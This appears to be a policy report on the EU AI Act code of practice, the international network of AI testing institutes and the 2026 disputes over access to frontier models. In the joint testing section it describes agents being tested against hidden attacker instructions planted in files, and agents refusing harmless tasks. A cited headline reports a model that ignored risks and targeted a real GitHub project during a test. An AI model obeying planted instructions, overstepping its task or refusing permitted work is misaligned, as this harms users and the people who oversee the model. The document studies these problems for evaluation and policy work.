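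The code's definition of "independent external" determines whether a test by a government institute can count. The evaluator must be a person or legal entity with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. UK AISI appears to meet this definition because the British government funds it. It relies on developers for access to unreleased models, but so does every other evaluator. The code neither names government institutes as evaluators nor excludes them. They may be the best choice for some risks, since UK AISI argues that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to assess dangers to national security.

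A government test would still have to meet the other conditions. UK AISI's cyber test of Claude Mythos Preview could count towards the assessment of cyber risk, but it would not cover biological weapons or manipulation. The institute would also need the access and time that the code prescribes.

CAISI's independence is harder to judge. The definition concerns dependence on the company, and CAISI does not depend on any developer for money. But its mission includes protecting American companies from foreign regulation, and its tests could help an American company comply with such regulation. The code mentions conflict-of-interest policies as one safeguard of independence, so the AI Office could ask about this.

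Officials in Brussels might also learn little about such a test. Evaluators control the publication of their findings, and a company may black out parts of its Model Report if the national security laws that apply to it require this. These questions began to matter in practice in 2026, when outside testers' access to new models was in dispute.

### Who signed and what they gained

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that the first signatories included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. At least one company on an earlier list, Accexible, was missing. Signatories can withdraw at any time,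 but a company may also drop off the list for other reasons, such as a merger.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). It must still meet its legal duties on those subjects and show in some other way that it does. Meta refused to sign any part of the code. No Chinese developer of advanced models was on the September 2026 list of signatories either.

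Signing the code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act. However, the code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the benefit more strongly, as a "presumption of conformity". In EU product law, that phrase normally applies to harmonised standards, the official technical standards that European standards bodies write.

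The practical benefits of signing are larger. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that for signatories, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code. The Commission also promised that if a company had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would assume good faith and help it to do so. Bertuzzi reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, which fits the rule that the Commission takes commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine.

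Providers that do not sign the code have to tell the AI Office what they do instead and explain how it meets their legal duties. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares their own measures with those in the code. These providers may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about how they work.

The Commission presents this as a consequence of having less information, which is reasonable, but it also puts pressure on companies to sign. Meta rejected the code but still has to prove its compliance by comparison with it. The code is voluntary in that a company can refuse it without breaking the law, but the AI Office is likely to judge every company against it.

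### How the code differs from an institute's advice

UK AISI and CAISI also publish methods, recommendations and guidelines, often on the same dangers as the code. A developer that disagrees with UK AISI's way of measuring cyber capabilities can ignore it without explaining why, but one that chooses not to follow the code has to show the AI Office that its own approach meets the Act.

The institutes' work may still gain some legal weight in Europe. Signatories must use test methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", which the code defines as the forefront of research, beyond what most providers already do. If an institute publishes a better test for biological risks, the AI Office could argue that a signatory should adopt it or something equally good. When signatories look for risks, they must also consider any information from the international network of institutes that the AI Office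 has endorsed for that purpose.

An institute can replace its advice as soon as it learns something new, whereas the AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years. Signatories will then be invited to sign the new version, so a company could presumably keep to the old text or leave. The chairs had wanted a procedure for emergency updates that would take effect immediately in very rare cases, but the Commission's FAQ mentions only the possibility of a streamlined process for updates.

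### Industry's influence and companies' own thresholds

People who suspect that industry shaped the code can point to how the Commission organised the drafting. The Commission says it invited model providers to special workshops with the chairs at each stage, in addition to the meetings open to everyone. Henna Virkkunen of the Commission seemed to regard this as an advantage. *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, a report by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes her describing the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". The cut from 16 commitments to ten also looks like a concession, but the number alone is weak evidence because drafters can merge commitments without weakening them.

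The chairs and vice-chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They replied that the chapter drew on several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and called it the best framework of its kind in the world. They were judging their own work, but the European Commission said the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations as well after the third draft. Some of the companies with the most influence were also unhappy with the result. Meta refused to sign, xAI rejected two of the three chapters, and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

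The code probably also resembles what companies already did. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with practices that leading developers had adopted voluntarily. METR's example draws on the code, common elements of companies' safety policies and a Californian law, so these sources must have a good deal in common. Basing rules on existing practice makes them workable and speeds their adoption, but it could also make companies' past habits the legal standard, even where those habits were too lax.

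Companies also continue to influence the code now that it is finished. Signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to ensure they apply the code consistently. The taskforce is a sensible place to settle what "adequate access" means, but the companies on it have an interest in the answer.

A more serious weakness is that companies are free to set their own thresholds. Calder chose the 50% success rate for its top cyber level, the network used in the test and the size of the safety margin. A competitor could choose 80% and a smaller margin, release a more dangerous model, and claim to be following the same code. The code limits this freedom by requiring companies to set measurable levels based on the model's capabilities and to justify them to the AI Office.

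The code's recitals say that the best methods for understanding these models are still developing, so a fixed number could soon be wrong. This defence is convincing for loss of control, which has no agreed test, but less so for cyber-attacks, where UK AISI has been running the same tests on successive models since 2023. The AI Office could at least publish a common set of reference tests for cyber-attacks and let companies explain why they use others.

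Until it does, the AI Office checks for lax thresholds mainly by comparing companies' frameworks. It receives every signatory's framework unredacted, so it can see which company's levels differ from the others' and ask why. That requires staff who understand the tests well enough to argue with the people who designed them. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs wanted the AI Safety unit to have 100 staff, almost three times as many as it had a year later.

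## Who does what in the international network of institutes

The AI Office's small testing staff can also borrow methods from other governments, mainly through a network of ten members, including UK AISI and CAISI, that compare ways of testing AI models. The network has no power to give orders. Shortly before its first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described it as a gathering of separate bodies with no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions.

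### From Seoul to San Francisco

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the network at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where governments signed a Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. The signatories wanted "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes, so that they would fill gaps in each other's work and produce comparable results. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the statement set no specific goals and only listed things that cooperation "may include", such as joint research and shared evaluations.

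The network's membership changed before its first meeting. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but take part only through the European Union, while France also has its own seat. In September the US government announced Kenya as the last of the initial members. The others were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The AI Office represents the EU and is the only member that is a regulator. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation", which includes the AI Office without mentioning regulation. The members also call themselves "technical organisations" and promise to cooperate "in line with our mandates", which leaves the Office free to enforce the AI Act outside the network.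 Their four chosen areas of work are research, testing, guidance on matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

They first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the US institute as chair. The meeting had three tracks.

The track on synthetic content covered AI-generated images, audio and text, including sexual abuse material and impersonation. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* reports more than $11 million in pledged research funding. South Korea made the largest pledge, $7.2 million over four years, although the $11 million seems to include only the first year of that pledge. The EU was not among the donors. Neither NIST nor the Commission named a lead for this track, but the US institute published its own guidance on synthetic content for the meeting.

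Participants in the testing track discussed a pilot exercise that the American, British and Singaporean institutes had led. The AI Office had a leading part in the third track, on risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), the Office coordinated the track's joint statement with the UK. Under the statement, risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many stakeholders, repeated over time and reproducible. These criteria are broad enough for any government to accept. Risk assessment was a natural subject for the Office because the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks.

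### The first joint tests

For the pilot exercise, the institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are false statements about material the model has been given. They found that small differences in method could change the results, as could the techniques used to optimise the model. Two governments could therefore get different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

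Members completed another exercise for the Paris summit in February 2025, testing how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The people grading the answers could see a language model's verdicts, and the participants later decided to hide those verdicts so that they would not influence the human graders.

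The United States is missing from the published lists for this exercise and the next one. Japan AISI refers to ten participating countries in its notice about the two reports, but the reports list nine participants.

### Testing agents for fraud and leaks

The members published their third and largest exercise, which tested AI agents, on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the other, on cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* explains that the main purpose was to learn how to test agents, so the scores mattered less than the problems the testers ran into.

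The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes three kinds of task in Singapore's strand. Some asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but included a hidden instruction from an attacker, for example in a file the agent had to read. In the rest, a harmless request could go wrong, as when one of several posts the agent was told to publish contained a password.

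Two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller one with open weights, each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages using simulated tools, for a total of about 2,800 attempts. Singapore's institute ran all of them, and the other institutes translated the tasks and graded the results in the languages they knew.

| | Larger model (A) | Smaller model (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tasks passed | About 46% | About 23% |
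| Range across languages | About 33% to 57% | About 14% to 35% |

In the earlier exercise on conversation, the best results reached about 99%. The participants cautiously concluded that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots. The models and tasks differed between the exercises, and each model attempted each task only once in each language.

An agent could also lower its pass rate without doing harm, by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to operate its tools in a harmless but risky one. A regulator that relied on the score alone could also mistake an incompetent agent for a safe one. The smaller model did about 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. The Canadian team, which graded the Farsi results, thought the model was worse at following the attackers' Farsi instructions, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi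 improved.

The participants also tested whether language models could replace human graders, which would help an office with few staff. The two models they tried disagreed with the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were more lenient in most languages. They sometimes passed an agent that had started on a malicious request and then stopped to ask a question, while the human graders counted the partial help as a failure. Automatic grading would therefore tend to make agents look safer than they are.

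### The AI Office's part in the cyber tests

In the network's third joint testing exercise, the AI Office, UK AISI and Australia ran the tests for the cybersecurity strand, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Four months before the results appeared, the AI Office had not carried out any technical evaluations. The contributors to the report include Simon Möller, one of the AI Safety unit's early recruits.

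The three bodies tested two openly released models, called E and F, on two sets of hacking challenges. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks and Intercode has 79, most of them easier. Each model had ten attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The testers then changed one setting at a time:

- the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is;
- the token limit, which they doubled to 5 million;
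- the wording of the instructions;
- the tools available to the agent.

They wanted to know which of these choices could distort a result. The choice of challenges mattered most, since both models did far worse on Cybench. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Temperature affected only Model E, whose average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperature, although it tried more varied approaches.

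The published conclusions and UK AISI's summary attribute this decline to Model F. The detailed analysis attributes it to Model E, which is more likely to be right because both the statistical model and the count of the agents' actions support it. The discrepancy does not affect the advice to try several settings on a few tasks before running a full test.

Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Model E used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was often repeating a plan that had already failed. Both models stopped gaining much before 1 million tokens. The participants warned that this might not hold for stronger models. In April 2026, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens, so a test with the 2025 limit would have badly underestimated it.

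Some failures were not caused by the models. One Intercode task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of technical faults, such as missing files or unavailable services, appeared in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The participants recommended checking that agents can complete every task, and considering whether to leave out tasks that repeatedly fail for technical reasons.

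These lessons are useful to the AI Office because its results may end up in court. A provider could challenge a finding by pointing to the temperature, the token limit or a faulty task, and the Office now has a shared record of how much each can matter. But the exercise is weak evidence of how much the Office could do alone, because UK AISI led the strand and supplied the statistical method, and CAISI supplied the agents and the Cybench software. Seah and colleagues do not record which of the three bodies tested which settings. Institutes from Canada, Kenya and South Korea also helped analyse the results.

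### A network without "safety" in its name

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, attributed the new name to "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of testing to keep up with the technology. The UK became Network Coordinator at the same time.

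The group had always concentrated on testing, so its new name describes most of its work accurately. The name also drops the word "safety" (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). The British and American governments had already removed that word from their own institutes' names, but the AI Office's testing unit is still called AI Safety.

In February 2026 the members published points on which they agreed, along with some open questions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the main points. Evaluators should decide beforehand what they want to find out, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, state how uncertain the results are, and look for faults in the records. These points closely match the lessons of the 2025 exercise.

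Members had not agreed on how much evaluators should publish about dangerous capabilities, or on how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it. Since August 2026 the AI Office has needed to know how to test whole systems, because it now supervises some products as well as models.

The members met again in Seoul, alongside the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and completed their first best-practice guide for third-party evaluators. It covers choosing tests, keeping them comparable, drawing out a model's full capability and recording the results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes three papers by individual members. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, Canada about what evaluators should disclose, and France about what to test first when time and money are short. The members plan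 to focus their next guidance on agents.

The AI Office may find the guide useful under the code of practice, which requires many signatories to use qualified outside evaluators but leaves much of the detail open. The guide does not bind anyone by itself.

Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, would like the network to reach more countries. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she proposed linking the network's work to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which all 193 member states established. That would give countries outside the network some say in what the institutes measure, but it could also slow a group that has made progress partly because it is small.

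### Planned, proposed and actual division of labour

The governments planned to share work but did not decide who would do which part. The mission statement lists four areas but assigns none of them to a member. The Commission hoped the testing track would eventually lead to "complementary testing among network members", and the US government wanted to avoid duplicated effort. According to CSIS, all members had equal responsibilities by default.

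Outside authors proposed more definite arrangements. CSIS suggested giving the stronger institutes, such as those of the US, UK and Singapore, more responsibility at first, and giving members a say in proportion to what they contribute. Adan and colleagues proposed full, associate and observer membership, and a small secretariat with permanent places for the most developed institutes. *Safer together*, a post by the non-profit The Future Society on the OECD's AI policy site, suggested that each institute specialise, for example in responding to incidents or in safety tests. It also proposed that members recognise each other's evaluations, so that a developer would not have to repeat the same test in several countries.

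What the members have actually done follows none of these plans exactly:

| Member | Main contributions |
|---|---|
| UK | Co-led the first two exercises; led the cyber strand; coordinates the network |
| Singapore | Co-led the first two exercises; led and ran the fraud and leaks strand |
| US | Chaired the network at its launch; co-led the pilot; hosted the San Diego meeting; supplied software for the cyber tests |
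| AI Office | Coordinated the risk assessment statement with the UK; helped run and analyse the cyber tests |
| Australia | Helped run the cyber tests; checked the English grading in the fraud and leaks strand |
| Japan | Co-led the language exercise; translated and graded tasks |
| Canada | Graded the Farsi results; wrote on what evaluators should disclose |
| France | Supplied tasks; tried a different grading prompt; wrote on priorities |
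| Kenya | Wrote ten new fraud tasks; translated and graded tasks in Kiswahili |
| South Korea | Tested the effects of temperature and model size; made the largest pledge for research on synthetic content |

Some members of the network have specialised. Singapore has taken on testing across languages and everyday harms, and the UK has taken on the cyber tests and much of the shared software. Several other members contribute knowledge of a language, which the larger institutes could not easily replace. The AI Office has no comparable speciality, and it made its two most visible contributions with the UK.

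Outside authors wanted the network to have a secretariat. None has been set up under that name, but the UK does some of the same work as coordinator. The Future Society had compared a secretariat that rotates between members, one based permanently in a single country, and one inside an organisation such as the UN or the OECD. A permanent host country offers continuity but may push its own priorities. The UK describes itself as coordinator "in 2026", which leaves open whether another member will take over.

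### Four levels of engagement between the AI Office and UK AISI

The most detailed plan for sharing work between a regulator and an institute is a policy brief from March 2025, published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, considered 15 activities that the AI Office and UK AISI have in common and asked how closely the two should work together on each. They distinguished four levels:

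| Level | What it means | Examples from the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Solving a problem together | Joint tests of models after release; a common register of incidents; joint preparation for AI summits |
| Coordination | Adapting separate work so that it fits together and avoids duplication | Agreeing who evaluates which systems; matching definitions of an incident; comparable ways to set risk thresholds |
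| Communication | Sharing information without expecting the other side to change anything | Testing tools; incidents reported at home; results of risk monitoring |
| Separation | Working independently | Tests that need sensitive information or access; cyber incidents at AI companies; risk thresholds that reflect national priorities |

The same activity can appear at several levels of cooperation. If both bodies wanted to know whether a released model could help someone make a biological weapon, they could test it together, divide the work so that one tested for this risk and the other tested cyber capabilities, or just exchange software. Under the brief, they would work separately if the test depended on secret information about weapons.

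The paper considered collaboration best for standards and international meetings, and coordination best for evaluations. It recommended communication for risk monitoring and incident reports, because the two bodies have different tasks and may define an incident differently. It also suggested that they sign a memorandum of understanding and rotate researchers between them.

One forecast was that UK AISI would lead on new testing methods, advanced capabilities and open-source tools, while the AI Office would make testing frameworks more uniform, build them into regulation and support outside evaluators. Later events broadly fit this. UK AISI supplied methods for the joint cyber tests, and the Office's planned workshop on embedded evaluators concerns the rules for outside testers. Staff have also moved between the two bodies, mainly from the Office to UK AISI.

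The brief is less convincing on the difference between a regulator and an institute. It mentions this difference as something to keep in mind, but bases its case for separation on sensitive information, limited resources and different priorities. It does not work out what happens when one partner can fine the company whose model both are testing. That was a distant problem in March 2025, but since August 2026 a joint test of a released model could supply evidence for a case against its developer.

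### What the members cannot easily share

Confidential information is the main obstacle to closer cooperation. Adan and colleagues warned that companies might be less willing to sign testing agreements if they knew the results would go to other governments. For example, if UK AISI tested an unreleased model with the developer's consent, found that it could attack industrial systems and told the AI Office, the Commission would have a reason to open an evaluation as soon as the model reached the EU market. The developer might then refuse the institute's next request.

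The AI Office receives unredacted safety frameworks from companies that have signed the code, including France's Mistral AI. Mistral would have good reason to object if its framework reached CAISI, which is part of a department that promotes Mistral's American competitors.

Some information is too dangerous to share widely, whoever owns it. Adan and colleagues thought that methods for testing national security risks might have to be shared only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. In 2026 the Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible, but would withhold material such as successful jailbreaks and test questions about biological weapons.

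The members have mostly avoided the problem by sharing methods. The pilot and the cyber tests used models that anyone could obtain, so no developer had to agree, and the 2025 report does not name the models. Adan and colleagues had identified testing software, evaluation standards and incident definitions as things institutes could share at little risk. Sharing methods helps the AI Office run its own tests, but it does not warn the Office about a particular model before release. Mutual recognition of evaluations would need more trust, because a government that accepts another's result has to know how the testers reached it.

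American distrust of European rules is another obstacle, although the US at first had its own reasons to welcome the Office. In 2024 CSIS argued that the network would give Washington "a direct line of communication" to the officials writing the code of practice, which would mostly affect American companies. Microsoft supported the paper financially, but the argument does not depend on that, since most providers of the largest models are American.

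The Trump administration has been blunter about national interests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values" and will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". CAISI's mission also includes resisting burdensome foreign rules, so its officials could help the AI Office improve its model testing while opposing the law under which the Office does that testing.

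The US has not left, however. At the Vancouver meeting, the members agreed to continue working together despite their different national approaches, according to MLex's *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. They can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on how much of that ability is acceptable. CAISI hosted the members five months after that meeting, and the network's 2026 guide builds on an American document. The US has a reason to stay because the AI Office may apply shared testing methods to American companies, and CAISI can influence those methods only from inside the group.

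The members' resources also differ widely. CSIS found in 2024 that most had budgets of about $10 million a year, while the UK was spending about £50 million, and that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would set up institutes. CSIS expected the AI Office's safety unit to have about 50 people, but two years later it had fewer.

This helps to explain why a few members ran the tests and the rest translated, graded or analysed. Results are easier to compare when one team runs every test, but the smaller members then get little practice in running tests themselves. The gap between members may also widen. Some AI companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with UK AISI because it did the best work, so the strongest institute gets more access to models and learns more from them.

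The Future Society warned that relying heavily on a partner for critical safety work could be damaging if political changes ended the cooperation. The AI Office relies on the UK for much of the shared testing software and on the network for methods it has not had the staff to develop. The US reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the British, then dropped the request, which suggests that access can depend on relations between governments.

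## Who got to test the strongest models in 2026

Between April and December 2026, UK AISI, the AI Office and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sought access to the same few American models. UK AISI relied on developers' voluntary cooperation, as did the EU bodies until August, when the Commission gained its legal powers. Anthropic's Mythos models offer the best comparison of the two approaches, because both sides wanted access to them and the US government intervened twice.

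### Three kinds of access

News reports in 2026 used the word "access" for three different arrangements.

*Tester's access* means that an outside body receives a model before release, while the developer can still change it, to find out what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. Davies, a computer scientist at UK AISI, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the institute shares the problems it finds, and the companies try to fix them and report back.

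*Defender's access* lets an organisation use a model to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected companies and institutions this kind of access to Mythos. Defenders learn how well the model finds software flaws, but little about other dangers or whether the developer obeys the law.

*Regulator's access* is the Commission's right under Article 92 of the AI Act to evaluate a model. It is the only kind of access that does not require the developer's consent, and it began on 2 August 2026.

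### April and May: the British test, the Europeans ask

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations when it announced the model on 7 April. UK AISI had access to test it and published its results within a week. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute had already acted on its findings, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

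European authorities had much less access. Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's said it was talking to Anthropic, though it had not been able to test Mythos. ENISA declined to comment. The AI Office was in contact with Anthropic because the company had signed the code of practice, but Politico could not establish whether those talks covered Mythos.

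Laura Caroli, a researcher who had worked on drafting the AI Act, thought the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview on the market. Some internal use also counts as placing a model on the market, but even if Anthropic's use had qualified, the Commission could not have compelled the company to do anything in April.

On 6 May the AI Office's head, Lucilla Sioli, told a committee of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not led to access to the model. She said the Office had analysed the model and found "significant capabilities", so it must have worked from documents, published results or what Anthropic told it. Anthropic had declined an invitation to discuss the model with the committee, citing short notice. That month 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen, calling for ENISA to get access.

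Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's legal powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes him and cites a Politico report of 11 May that OpenAI had offered the Commission a new model able to find and exploit weaknesses. Despite its headline, the article describes only an offer and continuing talks.

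George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the discussions for OpenAI, said the aim was to make sure that Europe's institutions, utilities and infrastructure were "properly defended". OpenAI was therefore offering access for defensive use. The offer was also good publicity for OpenAI while its main competitor was refusing access.

### June: a promise and an export ban

Anthropic changed its position at the end of May. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing and that Anthropic had told the Commission so over the weekend. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the discussions, but the Commission later confirmed that Anthropic had made an offer. Joining Glasswing would have given ENISA access to Mythos for defensive work.

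ENISA did not get the model for more than three months, partly because of the US government. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after officials learned of a jailbreak. The controls barred foreign citizens, including those employed by American AI companies, from using the models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of a Financial Times report. Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide for several weeks. A peer complained in the House of Lords on 16 June that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act.

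The government relaxed the ban in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) first reported a partial release. More than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions could now use Mythos 5 (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been lifted. Fable 5 could be released more widely, but Mythos 5 returned only to approved American organisations while the company worked with the government on adding others (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

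From July, no formal export ban kept Mythos 5 from ENISA, but Anthropic was still working out with the US government who could have access. The Commission had warned that American measures should not discriminate against partners. On 1 July it admitted that Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and promised to intensify its discussions with the company (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

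Besides the ban, a months-long dispute between Anthropic and the EU over the type and scope of ENISA's access contributed to the delay, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. No public evidence shows which caused more of the delay.

The ban's effect on the British is less clear. A minister told the Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. In October the institute and Anthropic published a review of a July cyber test of Mythos 5, so the institute may have kept some access while other foreigners had none. The episode still alarmed researchers in Britain. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* argued that decisions made abroad could quickly change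 which models the UK could use.

### September: ENISA gets a model and the British lose one

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August, and on 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, which he attributed to "constructive engagement with Anthropic". ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of the model's release on 3 September (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). ENISA got access to Mythos five months after Anthropic first announced it, or three months after the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

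By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it had launched on 1 September for approved American organisations only. The Commission said that ENISA would not receive it. ENISA therefore got an older model, after its release, and neither Anthropic nor the Commission would specify the configuration. If ENISA's copy had stricter safeguards than the versions other testers had used, its results could make the model look less dangerous than it was.

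UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 either. The Financial Times, citing British officials, reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Some officials suspected that Anthropic was acting at Washington's request but had no confirmation. In August, the newspaper had reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. The institute was still testing other companies' models. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute had examined GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

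On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person with knowledge of the matter and a senior administration official (enikos.gr, *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*). An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The American official justified the request by saying "they're American companies" and called it standing policy for every new frontier model (Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

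There is weaker evidence that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of this request. Politico inferred that the company had complied, and Anthropic declined to comment. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to "domestic and international partners". That is consistent with a government request, but also with the company being careful after the June ban.

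Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the model's launch that no organisation outside the US had access to it.

The White House had asked only for a delay, but a delay could leave the British institute without a role, because developers release models soon after they finish testing them. If American officials used most of the time before a launch, the institute would get the model too late to influence it.

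### October to December: the request disappears

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day Narayan said in a speech that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release.

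The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change, but according to NDTV Profit, he credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which brought ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Narayan's announcement proved less than it seemed to, because the one model he named as being evaluated by the institute was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while Politico's report had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not list all the other models, and that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. The government told Parliament in January that it gives no running commentary on which models the institute tests, so outsiders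 cannot easily check.

Better evidence came on 1 December, when the UK institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models completed the institute's hardest cyber test, "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*).

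By autumn, the UK institute could again test OpenAI's models, including one without the usual safeguards. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic ever gave the institute access to Mythos 5.1.

### Has the AI Office used its own right?

The Next Web presented ENISA's tests as one of the first clear examples of the system that the AI Act was meant to create. It cited Article 55 for the power to examine models, but Article 55 sets out providers' duties, and the power is in Article 92. Access under Article 92 requires a formal decision, whereas the Commission described ENISA's access as the result of talks, and the original offer was a place in Glasswing.

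| 2026 | UK AISI | ENISA | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Tester's access to Mythos Preview | None known | None |
| May | As in April | None; Anthropic made its offer at the end of the month | None; OpenAI offered the Commission a cyber model |
| June and July | Tester's access to Mythos and Fable before release; position under the US ban unclear | Defender's access promised but not delivered | None |
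| August | Not public | None | Regulator's access available in law |
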